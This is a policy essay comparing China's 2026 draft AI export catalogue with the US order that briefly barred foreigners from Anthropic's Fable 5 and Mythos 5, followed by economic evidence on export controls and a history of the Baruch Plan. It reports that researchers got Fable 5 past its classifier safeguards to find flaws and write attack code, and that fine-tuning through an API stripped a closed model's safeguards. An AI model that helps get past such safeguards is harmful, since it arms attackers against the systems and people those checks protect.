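Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not transfer abroad, or may transfer only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power (商务部, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register each transfer and give the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

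The ministry gave misuse as one of its main reasons. It told reporters that AI that writes malicious software and keeps altering it could be used against critical infrastructure, and that terrorists or criminals with such technology might endanger "humanity's common security". It said the controls would help keep AI under human control. The White House had given a similar reason in its fact sheet for the Diffusion Rule, warning that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

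The details appear in 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from a Chinese news magazine. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and of high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. The core technology of other large models would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

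- training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American rule;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Agent software would also need a licence if it passes certain accuracy tests and can either break a job into 20 or more steps or coordinate 60 agents at once. The draft covers the technology behind clusters of 10,000 or more AI processors, and designs for chips made with 14-nanometre or finer processes, but not the finished chips.

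The exemptions are wide. Foreigners could keep using any Chinese model through an API, a website or an app. Technology that a developer has already published falls outside the controls. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, as would transfers to computing centres that Chinese companies own and run abroad. The ministry says it would issue these licences almost as soon as the exporter files.

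### Do the controls fit the danger?

The ban on malware technology fits the ministry's reason well, because a program that disguises its own malicious code is dangerous whoever owns it. The conditions for large models fit less well, because rank and novelty measure a technological lead and only loosely measure danger. A model that drops out of the world's top ten because ten better ones have appeared can still do as much damage as before. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

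The exemption for open source is even harder to explain as a measure against misuse. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July, so any criminal can now download it. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third in the world on one independent index. As 荣 explains, the open version is exempt from the controls, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, also above 2 trillion parameters, is not, because Baidu has kept it closed. It makes sense not to restrict a file that everyone already has, but the automatic licences would apply to future releases too. A government that mainly feared misuse would examine publication most closely. China's rules are roughly what a government would write if it wanted to protect trade secrets while winning users abroad with free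 models.

An innocent explanation is that Chinese officials may sincerely believe open models do more good than harm, especially in poorer countries. The American rule also didn't restrict open weights. Under either system, a developer that couldn't get a licence to send a closed model to a foreign hospital could still publish the model's weights for anyone to download.

A dispute over the Chinese start-up Manus suggests that Beijing was also concerned about foreign competition. Manus made a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Meta was a likely competitor to Chinese companies and was unlikely to write malware against Chinese power stations. Chinese authorities forbade the sale in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. 荣 credits the case with pushing the new controls forward.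 The interim rules require exporters to register when control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner, as would have happened with Manus.

The solar technologies in the same notice support the same conclusion. They include engineering for factories that make at least 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year on one line. The ministry says solar technology has growing military uses, for example in space, but loss of control is not a concern with solar panels.

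Like the American rule, the draft restricts what companies send abroad but leaves them free to build and use the same technology at home. But China regulates AI at home through other laws. 荣 mentions one that bars under-18s from using AI romantic companions and requires chatbots to remind adults every two hours that they are not talking to a human. Such laws show that China is willing to restrict its own companies, though for harms that have little to do with malware.

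The draft has no country tiers, and the ministry says it targets no one. But officials will know where every transfer goes, so they could favour some countries without publishing a list. The ministry also promised easier terms for capacity-building projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. A body founded by the exporting state is not an independent judge of risk, even if any government that applies can join.

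### How outsiders read the draft

AsiaOne noted that the distinction between access and transfer could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight. The draft was milder than some had feared, since Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics stressed that export controls are usually not bans. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, saw the draft as a sign that the trade truce with Washington was fragile and warned that the United States might retaliate.

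Early practice supported the milder reading. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The government approved these exports within a week, but it can also refuse them. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was still letting models out while making clear that it could stop them. 荣, writing for Chinese readers, makes a similar point approvingly and describes the list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI governance.

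| Question | American rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the danger claimed? | Security standards do; flat caps mostly don't | Malware ban does; rank and size conditions mostly don't |
| Binds own firms? | In where they put chips and weights | In what they transfer abroad |
| Sorts countries by risk? | Three tiers that follow the AI industry more than risk | No tiers; easier terms for members of a China-backed body |
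| Can outsiders qualify? | Companies could, up to a limit; countries only by negotiation | Some kinds of export get automatic licences; no test for countries |
| Expires or faces review? | Public comments, no expiry date | Public comments, updates as technology ages, no expiry date |

### How a strategist could pass

Both governments made it easiest for their own companies to hold the technology abroad. An American cloud firm could build in Brazil after a Brazilian one had reached its cap, and a Chinese firm could run a restricted model in its own Malaysian data centre with an automatic licence that a Malaysian host wouldn't normally get. A regulator worried about safety would want this because it can supervise its own country's companies, and a strategist would want it because foreign customers stay dependent. The exemption for APIs could also serve either aim, since a developer can cut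 off a user who is building a weapon or a country that is building a competitor.

Someone who knew the five questions could write a rule that passed all of them and still protected a lead. Suppose every data centre in the world must earn a security certificate that costs its owner $50 million. The rule addresses a real danger, applies to domestic firms, applies regardless of alliances, has public conditions and is reviewed every two years. A cloud giant with a million chips pays $50 per chip. A national start-up with 5,000 chips pays $10,000 per chip, perhaps a third of the chip's price, and gives up. FedRAMP High already worked a little like this, because the largest American cloud companies had met it years before to sell to their own government.

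Sincere officials can also lack good answers to the questions. The Biden administration was days from leaving office, and a flat cap is quick to write. A government may also have good intelligence about smuggling in a particular country that it cannot publish.

The limits that remain after a buyer has met every condition are the most informative detail. Under the American rule, even a company with perfect security faced a limit, which the risk of theft can't explain. Officials could reply that a friendly country may change governments, and that no country outside the top tier should hold enough chips to matter if that happens. That is a national security reason, but a state that simply wanted to stay ahead would have set the same limit.

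## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models it had launched three days earlier. He gave the order in a private letter, whereas Washington and Beijing both published their rules and invited comments. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

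### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company offered it only to selected organisations, to let them repair their own systems before hackers had anything similar. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this programme, Project Glasswing, started with 12 partners. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when officials asked, but the episode damaged their trust in Anthropic. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before the June launch.

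Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went on general release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, watch each exchange with Fable 5 and block requests that look like hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon got round these safeguards, getting Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models, not just Anthropic's. At least five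 other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

In the letter, Lutnick required a licence to send either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export law doesn't count permanent residents as foreign persons. A Russian citizen with permanent residence in Texas could therefore have kept using Fable 5, but a British engineer on a work visa at Anthropic could not.

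### The reasons each side gave

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, gives the risk of such diversion as his reason. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions are fair, because he named a type of danger but gave no facts about it.

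*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account that Trump's adviser David Sacks gave on social media the next day. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had demonstrated the bypass, which he thought could make a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when the company refused.

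The bypass doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round and was never on public sale. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly on suspicions that a group with links to China had gained access to Mythos, which might explain the model's inclusion. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass and the controls.

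Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the most formal account in July, when he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through a formal review by other departments, and said it did not need one.

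Anthropic disputed the danger that same night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter had no specifics and that officials had given only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models could also find them, without any bypass.

Anthropic said two weeks of testing supported this. It reported that many less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same attack code, which its first statement had not mentioned. If so, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got this particular help from a Chinese model.

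Many security experts agreed with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the controls. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Anthropic had given her the report, so her review was not fully independent.

The government has a stronger argument in Fable 5's abilities than in the flaws themselves. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos, restricted by classifiers, and someone who gets past the classifiers for a harmless task may later get past them for a dangerous one. Anthropic replies that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that Amazon's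 researchers had only got through requests within that margin.

Outsiders would need the government's test results to judge between these arguments. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account is awkward for Kessler, who had named the same centre when members of Congress asked about the analysis. The centre's staff may have thought the safeguards were strong but the model was still too dangerous to spread. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations and ask whether his department had tested every model against the same standard (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

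The two sides disagree on whether Anthropic refused to act. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official as saying the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

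### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's own could use it too. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. By then officials seem to have cared more about who was using a model than about how well its safeguards worked. They had also stopped treating foreign nationality as a danger in itself, at least for people working for an approved employer.

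On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others raise them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

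Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models and offered computing power for joint research.

None of the three commitments concerns foreigners. Officials had barred people by nationality, then accepted better safeguards and closer cooperation as the remedy, which suggests that misuse was at least part of their concern. But according to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers usually use that word to mean making a system do what people intend, whatever country those people live in.

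### Reactions abroad

The European Commission warned on 14 June that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). At the time, Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Access became unequal on 26 June, when American organisations got Mythos 5 back. Four days later, Anthropic was still talking to the government about restoring it to its international partners.

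Politicians in Europe took the order as proof that they depended on technology a foreign government could turn off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when "a foreign government" turned it off. Bracy notes that the European Commission had proposed a package of measures for European chips, cloud services and AI earlier that month. Supporters of such plans already wanted more independence, and the shutdown gave them a vivid example of the risk of relying on foreign technology.

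Indian officials raised their worries about the "kill switch" with the US government on the sidelines of a summit on building AI supply chains without China. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's technology ministry, said afterwards that the Americans had assured him that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). Krishnan seemed to accept the official reason, saying the Americans were basically concerned about how people might use the models.

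The assurance covers only technology that India already has, so Washington could keep the promise and still hold back the next model. Krishnan mentioned that the Americans were considering a review of models before their release. Five days after he spoke, Lutnick wrote in a letter that he might reimpose the controls on Anthropic, and the letter's reported terms included no exception for India.

### Safety, dominance or a domestic quarrel

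A ban based on nationality doesn't match the danger well. An American criminal in Ohio can attack a hospital's computers as easily as a foreign one in Lyon, but Lutnick's order would have left the American free to use Fable 5. If officials mainly feared Chinese and Russian intelligence, they could have restricted access for those countries alone. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk of military misuse had some factual basis but says that requiring a licence for every foreign person on those grounds is "without precedent". The order would also do badly on most of the five design questions, since Lutnick published no conditions for access and set no end date.

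But the choice of nationality may reflect the law available to officials. They had asked Anthropic by phone to take the models down, which would have affected Americans too. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing of AI models. Officials could act within hours under export law, but it applies to foreigners. Even this use stretched the law, because the Commerce Department had told companies for years that using software over the internet was not an export.

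A wish for dominance explains the episode less well. The order damaged Anthropic, one of the companies that gave America its lead, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public and just after investors had valued it at $965 billion. The order also undercut Trump's programme for selling complete American AI systems to allies, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) observed. A government that wanted foreigners to depend on its technology would be unlikely to show them how quickly they could lose access to it. Trump had delayed an earlier version of his executive order because he didn't want to threaten the lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

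Other evidence also points to a quarrel between the administration and Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. After Lutnick's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having "kicked" Anthropic out of the building. An administration official said of the company, "They screwed us" (Axios' *They screwed us*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours stricter oversight of AI, noted that the same administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. He questioned whether objective security concerns had motivated the order (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

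Lutnick addressed his final letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, rather than to Amodei. By September he was saying that the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side", as quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He sounded more as if he had settled a dispute with the company than reassessed a cyber weapon.

Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had any influence, and OpenAI's experience that month gives that some support. OpenAI showed the government what its new GPT-5.6 models could do before releasing them. Officials asked it to start with a small group of vetted partners, and it agreed on 26 June, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't "quite" optimal. Altman was on much better terms with the administration and had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit nine days earlier. Officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had no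 reason to delay its main competitor's product, so they seem to have been worried about powerful new models in general.

Still, the government only made a request of OpenAI, but gave Anthropic an order with criminal penalties. Yet a source close to Anthropic says the company had also told the government about its launch several times, and officials had not objected. Timing may explain the difference, because Fable 5 was already on sale when officials heard of the bypass and GPT-5.6 was not. Officials may also have approached OpenAI partly because critics had spent two weeks accusing them of singling out Anthropic.

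Haste explains much of the rest. Within about a day of Jassy's call, the Commerce Department used a legal power for the first time and skipped the formal review by other departments that licence applications go through. The order barred some of the engineers who could have fixed the problem, and officials took two weeks to let them back. Most likely, officials were sincerely worried about hacking, had not examined the evidence closely and distrusted the company too much to accept its reassurances. That judgement relies heavily on anonymous officials and on Anthropic's own tests, and it could change if the government published its evaluation.

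The order shows that American officials can cut every other country off from the best available AI in an afternoon, and a hospital in Leeds or Delhi has to plan for that whatever the reason was. A single case can't show how often officials act from any of these motives. A better test would be how they treat a model as capable as Mythos, with a similar flaw in its safeguards, from a company the president likes. If they left that model on sale everywhere, the order against Anthropic would look much more like a grudge. If they let Americans keep it and made foreigners wait until long after the company had fixed the flaw, the charge of dominance would be much harder to rebut.

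## Who has gained and who has lost, as measured

Outsiders have little evidence of the intentions behind a restriction, but they can see its effects in company accounts, customs records and chip counts. Economists have used these data to estimate what export controls cost the American firms that lose customers and the Chinese firms that lose suppliers. The controls' effect on safety is much harder to measure.

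### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured how American suppliers' share prices moved when Washington put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or a similar list. Across 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, the shares of 156 suppliers fell within 20 days to about 2.5% below the price that general market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion.

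The economists also followed the suppliers' accounts for three years, comparing them with those of similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, though they did not significantly cut investment. The suppliers failed to replace the lost business with customers at home or in friendly countries. Many also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would pass the goods on.

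Nearly all of these events came before the AI chip rules of October 2022, and they involved restrictions on named customers rather than a performance threshold. The estimates therefore show how export controls usually hurt sellers, but they don't measure what the AI rules cost Nvidia. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found similar damage after Washington restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected firms also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls.

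AI chip companies have fared much better. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared the research spending of 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after the October 2022 rules. Companies that told investors the rules had affected them raised spending by 68%, compared with 27% for companies the rules did not affect. The most likely explanation is the AI boom, which suddenly increased demand elsewhere for the products the controls covered. The comparison can't show how much the affected companies would have spent if they had also kept their Chinese customers.

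Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion of that, or about 2%. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, reports that the company's forecast for the next quarter excludes China.

Losses for domestic sellers are evidence against simple protectionism, but a government might accept them to keep American AI developers ahead. A defender of the controls makes nearly this argument in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, replying that firms' relative competitive position matters more than lost sales. The defender's concern is that China reaches the frontier sooner and then sells products that displace American ones. A government that mainly feared China's army would accept the same losses, so they are weak evidence of which of the two aims mattered more.

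### What happened to Chinese firms and to America's allies

U.S. export controls have hurt the Chinese firms they target. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares firms on the Entity List with other Chinese firms, using financial data from 2012 to 2024. It estimates that being listed cut a firm's revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but did not significantly weaken measures that predict a firm's survival. Some of the lost business may have moved to new companies with the same owners, which the data would not show.

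Crosignani and colleagues found that listed firms replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before, though the replacements may have been worse or more expensive. Listed firms also seem to try harder to invent what they can no longer buy. One study reviewed by Albertson and colleagues found that a 2007 American rule raised research spending by roughly 50% at the Chinese firms exposed to it.

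Some of the clearest winners were in allied countries. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare products under American controls with products and destinations the controls did not cover. It estimates that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. Over the same period, other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment rose by an average of 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year. Exports of equipment to China rose by 139% from the European Union and 65% from Japan. Chinese buyers apparently bought the machines while they could because they expected tighter rules.

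The 21% figure is a poor measure of how many AI chips China went without. Customs categories are broad enough to put an AI processor and a washing machine's controller under one code, and factories in Taiwan can ship American-designed chips directly to Asian customers. The surge in equipment sales is more useful evidence of motive, or at least of competence, because neither a government seeking dominance nor one afraid of China's army would have wanted its allies to help China build more chip factories.

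### Who has the computing power

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish between having AI compute on a country's territory, owning the data centres and making the chips inside them. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which relays the Oxford University research, counts only 33 countries (32 in TechRepublic's *Global Divide*) with data centres that can train or run AI, 24 of them with chips suited to training advanced models. An earlier paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, called the countries with no such chips the "Compute Desert".

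A country can host a data centre without controlling it. American chipmakers supply over 95% of the world's AI chips, according to Voronoi. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, estimates that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. The US government could put pressure on those operators even after the chips have arrived.

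The United States has pulled further ahead since the controls began. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China. The Taiwanese site Yam News reports that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, though many are weaker models. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

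### How much of the gap the restrictions caused

Restrictions probably explain very little of the lack of computing power in most of the Compute Desert. The Diffusion Rule's import caps never took effect, and a country with an unreliable power grid and few customers who can pay for AI has no use for thousands of chips at around $30,000 each. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, points out that only a handful of countries have the compute, data, talent and capital for competitive frontier models. But it also counts 21 national projects to train smaller models from scratch as of June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

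Restrictions matter more to a buyer that has the money and electricity to use chips and lacks only permission to buy them. TechRepublic cites a report that a firm in the United Arab Emirates agreed to avoid Chinese technology in return for Nvidia chips. That concession is an effect of the restrictions, but it would not appear in a count of the chips the Emirates gained.

For China, a rough calculation helps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning the power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which would be about 0.9 million. They had also ordered some 2 million H200s, each of which does about as many calculations per second as an H100. If every one had arrived, China's share would have been

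(0.9 + 2.0) / (17.1 + 2.0) ≈ 15%

That would have tripled China's share and still left American companies far ahead. Beijing's own import limits also kept some of those H200s out. Much of the remaining difference is due to money. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to *US vs China*, a website that draws on the AI Index. The calculation may understate the effect of the controls, because without them Chinese firms might have invested much more from 2022.

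It also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated these by tracing how chips leave legitimate supply chains and by looking at what brokers sell inside China. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The controls fail to stop a lot of smuggling, but they still constrain China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because the controls limit its access to foreign memory and equipment.

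### The gap between American and Chinese models

China's models have caught up much more than its computing power has. *US vs China* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The March figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

Arena voters choose the answer they prefer, but few ask a model to break into a bank's computers. The figure also predates Mythos and its hacking abilities. The gap could therefore be small for everyday questions and large for the abilities that worry governments most. Percentage points don't convert into months, so the figure can't show whether the United States has the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic recommends.

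The narrowing gap shows that chips are only one factor. Chinese developers also improved their methods and, if the American accusations are right, distilled American models. The narrowing doesn't prove that the controls failed, since with more chips, Chinese developers might have caught up or pulled ahead.

### Whether the danger has fallen

None of these figures measures safety. Suppose a chip ban cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1% over ten years. That would be an enormous benefit, but nobody could see it in the data, because there would probably be no catastrophe with or without the ban. Researchers can look for intermediate signs instead, such as whether a rival's weapons programme has slowed or whether companies with a longer lead test their models for longer. But armies keep the progress of their weapons programmes secret, and companies may not publish how long they test.

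Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to models may undermine safety. The paper mainly covers models whose weights anyone can download. Most countries can't train a large model, but they can adapt a small one on ordinary servers. If governments stop developers from publishing weights and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects users to turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and suppliers under weaker rules. An auditor can inspect how a hospital uses a monitored cloud service, but may never learn about a copied model on the hospital's own computers.

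Gomes adds that closed models share one of the main weaknesses of open ones. Researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model by training it further through the company's own API, using as few as ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Closed models are therefore not necessarily safe, but OpenAI can screen such requests and close a customer's account, which no developer can do once the weights are public.

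The evidence that restrictions push risk out of sight is thin. Gomes points to DeepSeek's R1, a strong model released in January 2025 despite the chip controls, and to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Both cases show that people get round controls. Showing that the danger moved instead of shrinking would require comparing the misuse that restrictions prevented with the misuse they drove underground. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But office workers who ignore company policy are a poor guide to how terrorists or foreign armies behave. American and Chinese rules have mostly left developers free to publish model weights, so these examples all come from other kinds of restriction.

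Gomes concedes that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme capabilities. The narrower claim, that a restriction works less well when users have no supervised alternative, is plausible. It is a reason to pair chip controls with something like subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which would also address part of the excluded states' complaint.

### What results can say about intentions

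Even perfect measurements of gains and losses would not establish motive. Weyerhaeuser profited from a sincere effort to save an owl, and American AI companies could likewise profit from controls that officials adopted purely out of fear of China's army. Strategic measures can also fail, so if Huawei one day takes Nvidia's customers across Asia, that won't show that Washington never wanted dominance. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls limit China's access in the short term but have made its push for self-sufficiency more urgent and better organised.

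Effects are better evidence of motive when officials could foresee them. The Commerce Department issued the first chip controls less than two months before the release of ChatGPT, which set off the boom that now makes Nvidia's Chinese sales look small. Officials had little reason to expect that other customers would make up for the lost Chinese sales so quickly. Their willingness to impose that loss anyway is better evidence of their priorities than Nvidia's later profits are.

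## What archives showed about the Baruch Plan

Internal papers can show what officials wanted from restrictions, while company accounts and chip counts record only the effects. Most of the papers on AI controls are still secret, but the American and Soviet files on the Baruch Plan are now at least partly open. The United States proposed the plan in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union replied that the plan was a way to keep the American monopoly.

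### The American offer

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission. The State Department appointed a committee to prepare an American position, under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work. The result was the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it the most detailed American proposal of its time.

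The consultants doubted that inspectors alone could catch cheating by a government that ran its own uranium mines and reactors. They proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants hoped would be useless for bombs. Other scientists immediately, and correctly, doubted that it would be. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

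The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and its bombs last. The report didn't say when American factories would stop making bombs, or whether the authority should destroy existing bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the authority and the stages but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty, and Baruch wanted no such veto in atomic matters.

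Baruch also proposed that the authority survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks, and he left more of the mining and refining to private companies. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

### Ban first or controls first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by reversing the order and putting disarmament first. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that his proposal included no inspections.

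Only the United States had atomic bombs to destroy. It would have given them up within three months without knowing whether Soviet scientists were building their own. American soldiers were also going home, and Washington thought the Soviet army threatened eastern Europe. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure nobody else could arm.

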